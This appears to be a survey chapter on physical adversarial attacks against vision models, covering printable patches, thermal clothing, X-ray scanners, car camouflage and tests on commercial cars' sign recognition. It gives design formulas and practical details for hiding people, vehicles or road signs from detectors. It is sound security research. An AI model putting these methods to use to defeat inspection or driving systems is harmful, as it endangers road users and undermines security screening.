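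The first restriction is a mask, a grid with a 1 wherever the pattern may change the picture and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the pattern by the mask removes every change outside the chosen area. Digital attacks usually alter the background too, but someone with a sticker can't alter the sky behind a road sign, and the background changes as the camera moves.

The second term is the non-printability score, which Mahmood Sharif and colleagues introduced for eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition, as *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* recounts. For each colour in the pattern, the program measures the distance to every colour the printer can produce and multiplies the distances together. It then adds up the results for all the colours:

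NPS = Σ (over pattern colours p) Π (over printable colours q) |p − q|

Suppose a printer has just three greys, at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from black to white. A grey of 0.5 in the pattern matches one of them exactly, so its score is 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 = 0. A grey of 0.7 matches none of them and scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. Reducing the score therefore moves every colour in the pattern towards one the printer has.

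The third consideration is smoothness, usually measured by total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Take two designs on a 10 by 10 grid, both half black and half white. A checkerboard has 180 black-white borders and scores 180, while a design with a black left half and a white right half scores 10. A camera that blurs blocks of four cells together turns the checkerboard plain grey but leaves the two halves recognisable. Penalising total variation therefore pushes the attacker towards broad shapes that survive blur and distance, but it means giving up fine detail that might have fooled the model more efficiently.

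Researchers disagree on how to handle a printer's colour errors. Athalye and colleagues found that colours varied from one 3D print to the next, so they treated the error as another random part of the view. *TRAP* (2026), a study of attacks on robots, instead trains a small network to predict how digital colours will look once printed and photographed. Shrestha and colleagues object that the non-printability score usually relies on a generic list of colours, which may not match the printer in use.

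They also tested how much an accurate list of printable colours matters. They made two patches for hiding vehicles from a drone, one with a generic set of colours and the other with the duller colours measured from their own printer, and kept all other settings the same. In simulated images, the measured colours clearly strengthened the attack against three of six models that label vehicle pixels and clearly weakened it against two of four object detectors. When the researchers photographed printed decals on model vehicles, they recorded no successful attack, though this result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 13.3%. Limited inks constrain the attack, but the evidence doesn't support treating them as a defence.

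### Curved surfaces and changing light

On a curved object, part of the pattern faces away from the camera and the rest looks squeezed. Attackers predict this with a renderer, a program that draws 3D objects for films and games. They also need to trace each pixel in the picture back to the spot on the surface that gave it its colour. A differentiable renderer does this by calculating how much each pixel would change if a given spot on the surface changed.

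For one fixed view and one fixed light, Athalye and colleagues treat rendering as

t(x) = Mx + b

where x is the list of colours on the surface, M records how much each spot contributes to each pixel, and b covers everything the texture doesn't affect, such as the background. Suppose one pixel is 0.75 times the brightness of spot u plus 0.25 times the brightness of spot v. If brightening that pixel by one unit would raise the target's score by 2 points, brightening u by one unit raises the score by 1.5 and brightening v raises it by 0.5. Adding up these effects over all pixels and a sample of views gives the direction in which to change every spot. M and b are different for every view, so the program has to calculate them again each time.

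According to *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025), researchers have used newer renderers to optimise more than colour, including an object's shape and position, the lighting and properties of the sensor. Many recent attacks also start from a real scene. In 3D Gaussian splatting, a program fits a cloud of soft, coloured blobs to a set of photographs and can then draw the scene from new angles.

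The original version of this technique doesn't separate a surface's colour from the light that fell on it in the photographs. It also lets a blob change colour with the viewing direction, as a shiny surface does. An attack program can therefore make a car door look different from the left than from the right, which ordinary paint can't reproduce. To prevent this, Lou and colleagues store the surface's own colour separately from its roughness and the light, and let the attack change only the colour. They can then relight the car to simulate fog or evening sun while they optimise the pattern.

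Across six detectors in simulated driving scenes, the pattern lowered average precision from 61.3 to 6.8, while the best earlier method lowered it to 13.3. In photographs of a toy car with printed stickers, it beat the best competitor by about 6 points. Better simulation and attention to difficult views both contributed to the design. Either could matter for a bridge or a pylon, since a few dozen photographs might be enough to reconstruct one, but the researchers did not test structures of that size.

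### What has to change depends on the sensor

A printed pattern works on an ordinary camera because the camera measures reflected light, and ink changes which light a surface reflects. Other sensors respond to other properties of an object, so the same print may not affect them.

A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that a surface gives off. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the power a surface emits per square metre is

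emissivity × σ × T⁴

where emissivity is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the material, σ is a constant, and T is now the temperature in kelvins, counted from absolute zero. At room temperature, one extra degree raises the emission by about 1.4%. A black-and-white print whose inks have the same temperature and emissivity would look blank to such a camera, however striking it is to the eye. *AdvDyn* (2026) notes that thermal pictures also have a single channel of brightness instead of three of colour, so an attacker has fewer values to work with.

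Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* that turning a colour 3D model grey poorly imitates a thermal picture, so they built their models from real thermal photographs instead. The same clothes also looked different by day and by night, and indoors and outdoors, and they had to include all these conditions in the range of views.

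Baggage scanners measure how many X-rays get through an object. The derivation is short, and the trade magazine *Spectroscopy* sets it out step by step. A thin slice of material of thickness dx removes a share of the rays that reach it, and that share is proportional to its thickness, so dI = −μI dx. Adding up all the slices through a total thickness d gives

I = I₀ e^(−μd)

where I₀ is the intensity going in, I is the intensity coming out, and μ describes how strongly the material absorbs X-rays. If one centimetre lets half the rays through, two centimetres let through a quarter and three an eighth. A layer of ink is so thin that it changes almost nothing. An attacker would have to alter the material or the shape of what is in the bag. Adding an object can also only darken the picture, while a printed pattern can make a surface darker in some places and lighter in others.

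Many scanners take a second measurement at a higher X-ray energy. *XSeg* (2026) explains that at low energies, absorption rises steeply with the atomic number of the material. *CRaFT-XDet* (2026) adds that at high energies it depends mainly on density. Taking the logarithm of the formula at each energy and dividing one by the other cancels the thickness:

ln(I₀/I) at low energy ÷ ln(I₀/I) at high energy = μ_low / μ_high

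The ratio therefore identifies the kind of material, at least where the rays pass through only one, and the scanner displays it as a false colour. In an invented example, a light material has μ values of 0.20 and 0.16 per centimetre at the low and high energies, and a heavy one has 4 and 2. Twenty centimetres of the light material and one of the heavy both let through 1.8% of the low-energy rays, so they look equally dark at that energy. At high energy, the light material lets through 4.1% and the heavy one 13.5%. Changing the thickness alone cannot make one material look like the other at both energies. The classifier may still make mistakes with these measurements, but an attacker has far less freedom than with ink on paper.

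### What the attacker needs to know

All of these methods need a way to find which changes push the model towards the wrong answer. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, sort attackers by what they can see. The last column of the table adds a plausible example from inspection.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker can see | How the attacker finds a useful change | Who might be in this position |
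|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's structure and weights | Calculates the effect of every pixel directly | An insider at the software company |
| Query-based, with scores | The model's confidence in each answer | Makes small changes and watches the scores | A customer with access to the software |
| Query-based, answers only | The final answer | Searches for the point where the answer flips | Someone who sees only whether an alarm goes off |
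| Transfer | A different model, the surrogate | Attacks the surrogate and hopes the result carries over | An outsider |

A white-box attacker can calculate how a small change to each of the 150,528 inputs would affect the score with one backward pass through the network. An attacker who sees only scores could test one input at a time, but that would take more than 150,000 queries for a single step. Practical methods need far fewer, but still a large number for an airport checkpoint. If each query means making a new object and sending it past a real camera or scanner, the attack takes much more time and money and is more likely to be noticed. A query-based attacker would probably want a copy of the software to test on, and the owner can limit that risk by restricting access and watching for unusual series of similar pictures.

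Research on physical attacks relies heavily on white-box access. Yan and Yin list 50 well-known attack methods and mark only two as physical, both of them white-box. Eykholt and colleagues defend assuming such access because an attacker may be able to reconstruct a car's model from the car itself, and because defenders should prepare for a strong opponent. Success rates from such studies still tend to overstate what an attacker without that access could do.

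How well a pattern designed on one detector fools others varies widely. Lou and colleagues designed theirs on the detector YOLOv3, whose average precision fell from 52.5 to 2.3. The same pattern cut the average precision of another detector, YOLOX, from 74.0 to about 3, though it was designed without access to YOLOX. It had much less effect on two large general-purpose vision models, lowering DINO's score from 89.9 to 74.2 and GLIP's from 93.9 to 67.5.

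Similarity between models doesn't reliably predict whether an attack will transfer. Shrestha and colleagues designed the patch with measured colours partly on the model SegFormer-B0. In simulation, the share of vehicles that model lost track of was 12.7 percentage points higher with the patch than with an ordinary decal of the same size. The difference was 1.7 points for a larger version of the same model and 59.6 points for DeepLabv3, which has a quite different design. An owner who keeps a model secret therefore can't tell from its design alone how much protection secrecy gives, and would have to test the model with attacks built on several surrogates.

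A physical attacker needs a good guess at T as well as knowledge of the model, because the formula uses both. A contractor who takes the inspection photographs knows the camera, the distance and the light, even if they know nothing about the model. A smuggler may not even know how the bag will lie on the belt.

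## Controlled experiments with printed, painted and 3D-printed objects

Kurakin and colleagues photographed flat sheets of paper from nearly straight ahead. A camera on a passing car or drone captures an object from many distances and angles, and in early 2017 nobody knew whether a physical attack would still work under those conditions. The first experiments to test this gave conflicting results, and the reason for the conflict also explains much of the variation in newer results.

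### An early objection, and a turtle

In July 2017, Lu and colleagues reported an experiment in which they altered pictures of stop signs with the standard digital methods, printed them, and photographed the prints from a range of distances and angles. A trained network classified most of the photographs correctly. The researchers suspected that the alterations worked only near the scale they had been computed for, so a car approaching the sign would misclassify it for a short stretch of road at most. They argued that adversarial examples would probably have little practical importance if nobody could build one that worked in most viewing conditions.

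Later that year, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball designed to fool the classifier Inception v3. They had full access to the classifier and optimised each object's colours over many simulated views. They then photographed each object from 100 viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and recognised it as a turtle in 2. The baseball was designed to be classified as an espresso. The classifier gave it that label in 59 photographs, another wrong label in 31, and the correct label in 10. It recognised both objects when they had their ordinary colours.

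The turtle disproved the objection in its general form. Lu and colleagues had tested only patterns computed for a single view, and their finding that such patterns usually fail when the distance or angle changes still stands. The turtle also gives little evidence of how often attacks like it work, because it was one object, photographed by the people who made it, and the same method did much worse on the baseball.

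### Stickers, patches and people

Eykholt and colleagues came closer to the situation Lu and colleagues had in mind by putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They had full access to the two small road-sign classifiers they attacked. For each test they took 15 still photographs, from about 1.5 to 12 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. One classifier classified the sign as a speed limit in all 15, and the other gave the intended wrong answer in 12. When they filmed the sign from a moving car, the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames for one classifier and 87.5% for the other. A pattern that looked like graffiti succeeded in only 10 of 15 still photographs.

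In *Standard Detectors Aren't (Currently) Fooled by Physical Adversarial Stop Signs* (2017), Lu and colleagues pointed out that the stickered-sign experiment cropped each picture to the sign and resized it before classifying it, which removes most of the effect of distance. A detector has to find the sign in the whole picture first, and two standard detectors still found the stickered signs. The criticism was fair, but detectors can be fooled too. In *ShapeShifter* (2018), Chen and colleagues fooled one of the two, Faster R-CNN, with printed stop signs designed for it. None of these tests used the sign-recognition systems in cars on sale.

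Both the turtle and the stop sign needed a pattern made for one particular object. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown and colleagues removed that requirement by optimising a single round patch over many pictures, positions and sizes, so that it would work beside almost any object. In their best-known demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed patch lay beside the banana, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. They measured success rates only on image files, where the patch produced the label "toaster" more often than an ordinary picture of a toaster of the same size did. They needed this comparison because "toaster" is a reasonable label for a scene containing both a banana and a toaster if the classifier can give only one.

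Hiding an object from a detector is harder than changing a label, because a detector considers many candidate boxes in each picture and the attacker has to lower the score of every box that fits the object. In *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé hid people from the detector YOLOv2, again with full access to the model. When they pasted their patch into image files, the detector found only 26.5% of the people it had found before, compared with 87.1% for a patch of random noise. They then printed the patch and filmed people holding it in front of their bodies. People disappear from the detector's output in the footage, but the researchers did not publish a success rate for the printed patch.

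Newer detectors are also vulnerable. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the 2019 method with their own on image files, using a scale where unaltered images score an mAP of 100. Patches designed with the 2019 method for each detector lowered the score to 5.7 for YOLOv2, 15.8 for the much newer YOLOv9 and 39.4 for Faster R-CNN. The team's own patches lowered it further for all three.

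### How much is lost between computer and object

The first experiments showed that physical attacks are possible, but they rarely measured the same attack before and after manufacture. Four recent studies give figures for both. Zhu and colleagues made clothing that hides people from a thermal-image detector, and eight volunteers wore it. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to design camouflage for a whole car, then covered a 1:18 scale model with it. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) report on printed patches for full-size cars seen from 40 to 60 metres up. Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles.

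| Attack | What the figures measure | On the computer | With the real object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, thermal camera | People the detector missed | 86.4% | 80.1% indoors, 76.9% outdoors |
| Car camouflage, against the four detectors used to design it | Pictures with confidence below 50% | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Car camouflage, against convolutional detectors | Same | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Car camouflage, against transformer detectors | Same | 80.0% | 70.6% |
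| Patch on a car, from above | Share of the detector's confidence removed | 54–73% | 25–80% |
| Patches around a car, from above | Same | 79–86% | 25–57% |
| Decal with real printer colours, from above | Vehicles the model lost | 12.1% | 0 of 21 |

The thermal experiment is the most careful of the four. Zhu and colleagues filmed the volunteers in the attack clothing, in ordinary clothing and in clothing with the same elements placed at random, collecting 2,000 images of each. The random arrangement hid people in 38.2% of simulated images, 26.5% of indoor ones and 23.0% of outdoor ones. Subtracting these rates from the attack clothing's rates in the table leaves 48 percentage points in simulation and 54 in both physical tests. The design's contribution therefore did not shrink in the physical tests, and the drop in the attack's success rate from 86% to about 80% coincides with a drop in the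 effect of any such clothing. The comparison is imperfect because the simulated camera stood 2.5 to 5 metres away and the real one 3 to 7 metres, but it is much more informative than the attack's success rate alone.

The success rate in that experiment also depended on distance and posture, which the wearer would find hard to control. It stayed above 78% from 3 to 8 metres and fell quickly beyond that. When standing volunteers crossed their arms, it dropped from 81% to 61%.

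The car camouflage's success rate was 9 to 11 points lower on the physical model than in simulation. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the simulator, whose scenes did not match the places where they photographed the model. A 1:18 car photographed from one metre fills as much of the picture as a real car at 18 metres, but it does not reproduce a full-size car's paint and reflections, or the air between a distant car and the camera. A bigger weakness is that Liu and colleagues give success rates to two decimal places without saying how many photographs they rest on, and give no rate for a model car with an arbitrary pattern. The result is good evidence that most of the effect survived, but it does not establish whether the loss was 5, 10 or 20 points.

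In the aerial experiment, simulation did not reliably predict which attack would work better with physical patches. Patches laid around the car reduced confidence the most in simulation, but the patch on the car itself did better in most of the filmed tests. Woo and Lee suggest that patches on the ground depend on an exact arrangement of car, patch and background, which small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb. A patch on the roof, by contrast, moves with the car.

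The size of the loss is less certain than the change in ranking. The digital measure averages each picture's drop in confidence, while the physical one compares average confidence with and without the patch, because matching pairs of aerial pictures are hard to get. The physical figures cover three cars and 7,351 video frames, or about five minutes of film at 25 frames a second. Woo and Lee credit the table of physical results to a 2022 experiment by Du and colleagues, so these may be older measurements.

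In the computer tests, the detector's mAP was 56.2 for unaltered pictures, 20.0 with a random pattern on the roof and 6.0 with a designed one. The random pattern alone therefore accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost. There is no such comparison for the printed patches, so it is unknown how much of their effect came from the design.

### What ink limits cost

Shrestha and colleagues measured separately how much a pattern weakens when it is made printable and when it is actually printed. In simulation, a decal with no restrictions hid 4.2% of vehicles from SegFormer-B0, one of the models used to design it. When a decal of the same size had to be coarse, smooth, limited to a set of inks and similar to an ordinary commercial design, the rate fell to 0.1%. The four restrictions together removed nearly all of the effect, but this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

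Limiting the inks alone has a less predictable effect. The researchers optimised decals with three sets of colours that matched the printer's in number, lightness and strength of colour, and differed mainly in hue. The success rates were 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%, compared with 15.1% for the printer's real colours. Increasing the number of inks from 3 to 32 made no consistent difference. Each decal came from a single optimiser run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the gap between 3.5% and the other rates is too large for that.

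The printed decals failed in all 21 photographs, although the simulation had predicted a success rate of 12.1%. If the photographs were independent trials, an attack with that rate would fail in all of them about 7% of the time. But they came from only seven camera positions, each under three kinds of light. If photographs from the same position succeed or fail together, there were effectively seven trials, and the attack would fail in all seven about 40% of the time. The true success rate could then be as high as 35%, compared with 13.3% if every photograph were independent. Shrestha and colleagues say that their data cannot establish a gap between simulation and reality. The one success they saw came from closer than the simulated range.

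They cite earlier work by Hartnett and colleagues, who printed patches for overhead detectors and concluded that the attack was much harder there than in previous settings. Attacks on small, distant objects probably lose more effectiveness when made into physical objects than attacks on a person a few metres away. But the four studies used different measures, targets and controls, so they don't provide a factor for converting a digital success rate into a physical one.

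### Rendered scenes as a second kind of experiment

Physical tests are slow, and their conditions never repeat exactly. If one patch does better than another, the reason may be a change in sunlight between tests. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares 23 physical attacks against 48 detectors entirely in simulation, with more than 8,000 evaluations. Testing each attack once against each detector takes 1,104 tests, and testing at several distances or in different weather multiplies that number. A renderer can show all 23 patterns on the same object from the same position in the same light, so any difference in the results comes from the pattern or the detector.

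In the simulated part of the decal study, Shrestha and colleagues knew the exact height and angle of the virtual camera in every picture, so they could measure the effect of both without the many flights this would have taken outdoors. For SegFormer-B0 and views from nearly straight above, the decal succeeded 69.1% of the time from 19 to 30 metres up, but only 3.6% of the time from 50 to 63 metres. Averaged over all heights, the rate was 28.9% within 10 degrees of vertical and zero beyond 60 degrees. A plain reference decal of the same size had almost no effect at any height or angle, so the decline is specific to the designed pattern.

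The drawback of simulation is that its results may not hold for real objects. *AdvScene* tests whether they do. The researchers reconstructed seven real scenes from photographs, each containing an object such as a road sign, a laptop or a book. They designed a patch for each object, printed it, stuck it on the real object and took photographs from many positions, about 305 per scene on average. They also inserted the patch into the reconstruction and rendered the scene from the same positions. For comparison, they repeated the test with the common shortcut of stretching a flat image of the patch to fit the view and pasting it on. The figures are the percentage of pictures in which the classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer.

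| Distance | Viewing angle | Real photographs | Reconstructed scene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2 | 31.7 | 57.7 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7 | 63.7 | 44.5 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0 | 53.4 | 47.2 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7 | 42.2 | 13.9 |
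| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2 | 34.8 | 8.3 |
| All | All | 45.3 | 46.0 | 51.7 |

Many studies test patches by pasting them into pictures. At close range and steep angles, this method predicts success in 60% of pictures, although the real patch almost never worked. The reconstructed scene is far more accurate up to 3 metres. Beyond that, it greatly overstates the attack's success, perhaps because the object covers few pixels and small errors in the reconstruction matter more.

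The overall figures don't show this because overestimates in some rows cancel underestimates in others. *AdvScene* reports 99.3% agreement between the reconstruction and reality, which is 100 minus the difference between 46.0 and 45.3. By the same calculation, the pasted patch scores 93.5%, even though it is wrong by 60 points in one row. In the real photographs taken from 1 to 3 metres, the patch unexpectedly worked best at the steepest angles. With only seven objects, one or two of them could be responsible.

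After checking the near and middle distances, the researchers rendered 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, each from 2,457 views. They subtracted the rate at which models failed without a patch from the attack's success rate, except in tests where the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer. Success was usually highest near the view they had designed the patch for and fell as the camera moved away. In the driving scenes, the drop differed between left and right because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side.

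They also varied how they designed the patch, and the results support both sides of the 2017 dispute. As Lu and colleagues had found, patches optimised for one view had almost no effect from anywhere else. Optimising over changes of position, size and perspective made patches work over a much wider area, which agrees with the findings of Athalye and colleagues. Optimising over blur and noise alone hardly helped. Even the best patches worked only within a limited range of distances and angles, and making them larger raised the success rate without removing those limits.

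These renderings leave out changes in lighting, shadows, weather, motion blur, printing flaws, glossy surfaces and the camera's processing. Other simulators include some of these. For example, the driving simulator that Liu and colleagues used has sunny and overcast skies at noon and at dusk. But every simulator leaves out conditions that nobody programmed, such as a patch stuck on slightly crooked or a surface left in the rain for a month. Simulations are therefore better for comparing attacks and finding the conditions that matter than for predicting how often an attack would succeed outdoors.

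### From "it can happen" to "how often"

One success under fair conditions shows that an object can fool a given model, even if later attempts fail. The turtle experiment showed this for a classifier, and the thermal clothing experiment, which had proper controls, showed it for a modern detector. Estimates of how often such objects fool an unknown system depend on which systems, views and attackers the experimenters sample, and most of these studies sample very few.

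The choice of detector seems to affect an attack's success more than the step from digital design to physical object. Clothing that Zhu and colleagues designed to fool YOLOv9 hid people from that detector in about 80% of real photographs, less than 10 percentage points below the rate for the digital design. The same clothing worked in 50.1% of photographs with YOLOv8 and 18.6% with DINO, which has a quite different design. When they designed a new pattern using three detectors at once, the rates in real photographs rose to 68.3% for YOLOv8 and 57.3% for DINO, so an attacker without access to the target detector can recover much of the loss. All of these are well-known detectors that anyone can download, so the figures can't be taken as a forecast for private software trained on images of cracks or luggage.

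Experimenters also choose the viewpoints. Yan and colleagues tested their printed patch at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. They treat 1.5 metres as a far-range condition for surveillance, but few surveillance cameras are that close to the people they film. If 18 of 20 trials succeed, the observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%.

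A pattern made for a single picture can look far more effective than one that has to work repeatedly. Shrestha and colleagues optimised a separate decal for each of 24 simulated pictures, and all 24 succeeded. The one decal they had designed for every vehicle and view, under the same limits on colour and detail, succeeded in 10 of the 24. Published pictures of a vehicle vanishing completely may show patterns made for just that picture, and readers often can't tell. The comparison fits the earlier reasoning that a fixed factory camera is the easiest target, although these single-picture decals existed only on the computer.

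Researchers can also choose what to report, often without meaning to mislead. Woo and Lee conclude that training patches on simulated weather does not help the attacker, because those patches reduced the detector's confidence less in all six comparisons. By mAP, which they report in the same table, the weather-trained patches were stronger in all six. Most attack papers also report only one run of the optimiser. In the decal study, a single run favoured the real printer's colours on all six segmentation models, but after three runs the advantage was clear on only three models.

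Failed attacks can also mislead. In one test by Shrestha and colleagues, a segmentation model appeared almost immune, with an attack success rate of 0.5%. They then found that their optimiser had not been working properly on that model, and fixing it raised the rate to 5.9% with the model unchanged. A system that survives a test has only been shown to resist that particular attack, and a more skilful attacker may do better.

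Zhu and colleagues counted a person as hidden when the detector's score was below a threshold of 0.7, and found that the attack's success rate rises with the threshold. The same attack would therefore succeed less often against an inspection system that uses a lower threshold.

Finally, nearly all these success rates are per photograph, while an inspector cares about the rate per object. Suppose a patch hides a defect on a bridge in 80% of photographs, a drone takes five photographs of it, and one alarm is enough to send somebody to look. If the photographs were independent, the patch would hide the defect in all five only 33% of the time. If the patch always worked in either all five or none, the figure would be 80%. The true figure probably lies between the two and depends on how much the five views differ, which can't be determined from the rate per photograph.

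## Tests on commercial products and whole systems

Most of the experiments so far tested attacks on models that the experimenters had chosen and could inspect. In a commercial product, the model is usually secret, and other software processes its output before anyone acts on it. Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from cars, because researchers can rent one and drive it past an altered road sign.

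### Thirty combinations on four cars

RP2, SIB and FTE are published methods for hiding road signs from research models, and all three had also worked on models they weren't designed for. RP2 comes from the team behind the original stop-sign experiment. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried the three methods on four car models from 2023 and 2024, whose cameras read signs and show them to the driver. The carmakers keep their sign-recognition models secret, so the researchers designed the patterns on two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

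Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise 25 mph signs, so there were five functions to attack. Three methods and two surrogates made 30 combinations. The researchers tried each combination three times, driving at 5 mph across an empty rooftop car park in bright sun. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which is before reaching a stop sign or when passing a speed limit sign. All four cars showed the unaltered signs on every pass.

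The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, it worked on all three passes, hiding the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. The published rates also predicted poorly which attacks would work. The two successful attacks, RP2 and SIB, had published transfer rates of 18.9% and 46.1%. FTE failed on every pass, despite a published rate of 89.8% and an earlier reported success against a commercial car.

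Part of the drop comes from the way of counting, because the average from the original papers is based mostly on video frames and the average from the car test is based on whole passes. Errors in rebuilding the attacks are a less likely explanation. None of the three teams had released its code, but the rebuilt attacks scored 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% on the models they were designed for, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers.

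Three passes are so few that an attack that fails every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63%. The pattern across all 90 passes is more informative. The six successes filled all three passes of two combinations, which would happen about once in 1.4 million tries if successes fell at random. Success therefore depended on the pairing of pattern and car, and hardly at all on luck during a particular pass, at least in steady sunshine.

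The 6.67% figure is therefore misleading for a patient attacker, because it applies to someone who picks a combination blindly. Someone who can rent the same car could try all the patterns first and keep one that works. A smuggler or contractor could do the same if they got hold of the inspection software.

Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands.

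### Signs that stay in memory

To find out why the attacks did so badly, the researchers parked each car, placed an ordinary sign in its view for one or three seconds, and removed it. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, then drove past the spot. Ordinary tracking software drops an object about three seconds after last detecting it. In every trial, three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after a minute and cleared it only after passing the place where it had stood.

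When a car has such a memory, an attack that hides a sign must not lapse for long enough to let the car store a detection, because the car will then keep the sign until it is needed. A pattern that makes the car report a nonexistent sign needs to work only once.

The researchers describe this memory as one possible major factor, but their results show that it can't be the only one. All six attacks failed on the fourth car, which had no such memory, and the one car they fooled has it. Differences between the carmakers' models and the two surrogates probably matter at least as much, but nobody outside the companies can check that.

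### The arithmetic of repeated views

The cars started about 50 metres from the sign. At 5 mph that distance takes 22 seconds, and a one-second glimpse was enough to store a sign, so a car had roughly 20 chances to see it. Suppose an attack hides the sign with a probability of 90% at each chance, and that the chances are independent. The probability that it hides the sign throughout the approach is

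0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Now suppose a different pattern produces a false sign with a probability of only 10% at each chance. The probability that it succeeds at least once is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The hiding attack succeeds nine times as often as the other attack in single frames, but it succeeds in only 12% of passes, while the other succeeds in 88%. At 30 mph the car covers the 50 metres in under four seconds. With four chances, the hiding attack succeeds in 66% of passes and the other in 34%. The slow rooftop test was therefore harder on the hiding attacks than an ordinary road would be.

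Wang, Xie and colleagues turn this into a formula that works when the success rate varies with distance. They divide the approach into n equal bands and write fᵢ for the share of frames in band i in which the attack works:

hidden throughout = Π fᵢ^(d / nvt)

false sign at least once = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(d / nvt)

Here d is the length of the approach, v is the car's speed, and t is the time the car needs to store a sign. The number of chances is d/(vt), divided equally among the bands in the exponent. If both attacks have the same success rates, the false sign always does at least as well as the hiding attack, because it needs to work only once, while the hiding attack must work at every chance. For example, with five chances and a 50% success rate at each, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the false sign 97%.

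Against the model it was designed for, the published attack RP2 had success rates of 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% in six bands from 0 to 30 metres, an average of 56.8%. At 30 mph, the formula gives a success rate of 15% if the car needs a full second to store a sign and about 2% if it needs half a second. The low success rate between 5 and 10 metres reduces these results the most. The experiment showed only that one second is enough to store a sign, so the researchers averaged over storage times of up to one second and over three speeds.

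| Hiding attack | Attacker's access | Average over frames | Calculated with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | White-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | White-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | White-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Average of all three | Transfer to six other models | 39.1% | 12.6% |

Another version of SIB produces false stop signs. With white-box access, it works in only about a third as many frames as the hiding version, but with memory included, it succeeds 87.6% of the time, almost twice as often. On the six other models, the rates are 64.2% for false signs and 12.4% for hidden ones.

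A later test on real cars fits this prediction. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make patterns that look like logos or graffiti but that models classify as road signs. Without access to the models in two commercial cars, they succeeded 97% of the time across two types of sign and several positions. A better way of designing patterns may explain much of this, since their method also beat older false-sign attacks on research models. Even so, 97% on commercial products is far above 6.67%, and the hiding tests don't show that commercial cars resist physical attacks in general.

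### From the detector to the brakes

A self-driving system has to plan a path and brake, not just show a sign on the dashboard, and an error in the detector may not affect how the vehicle drives. Engineers distinguish an attack's component-level success, where the model gives the wrong answer, from system-level success, where the vehicle does the wrong thing.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how stop-sign attacks affect detectors alone and a complete driving system. They printed full-size signs carrying published attacks, filmed them from the road from 45 to 4 metres away, and recorded how often each of four detectors found the sign in each distance band. They fed those detection rates into a driving simulator with complete tracking, planning and control software. The best attack had a success rate of 71.2%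 against the detectors alone. In the simulator, no attack made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed.

The tracker explains this. It starts following a sign after several detections in a row and drops it only after a run of misses. At 30 mph the simulated car needs about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, the detector YOLOv3 still found the sign carrying the SIB pattern in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker was already following the sign when the car had to brake.

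The figure of 71.2% also overstates the attack's effect. It averages nine distance bands for the old detector YOLOv2, which never found even the unaltered sign in the five bands beyond 20 metres. Those five bands count as almost perfect successes for the attack. In the four nearer bands, the detector missed the altered sign 35% of the time on average and the ordinary one 24%, so the pattern accounts for about 11 percentage points of the misses there. Success rates for attacks on inspection models can be inflated in the same way, since a model that can't detect a hairline crack from far away will seem easy to fool at that distance.

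Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks for the whole system, concentrating on the distances at which a detection affects braking and matching the sign's apparent sizes to those in a real approach. Against YOLOv5, this raised the success rate against the detector alone from 41.0% to 62.3%. The share of trials in which the car ran the stop sign rose from zero to 100% at 35 mph and 80% at 30 mph, but reached only 10% at 25 mph, even with a further adjustment. Averaged over the attacks and speeds they compared, the increase was about 70 percentage points. Testing a system only against published attacks can therefore miss serious weaknesses to attacks designed for it.

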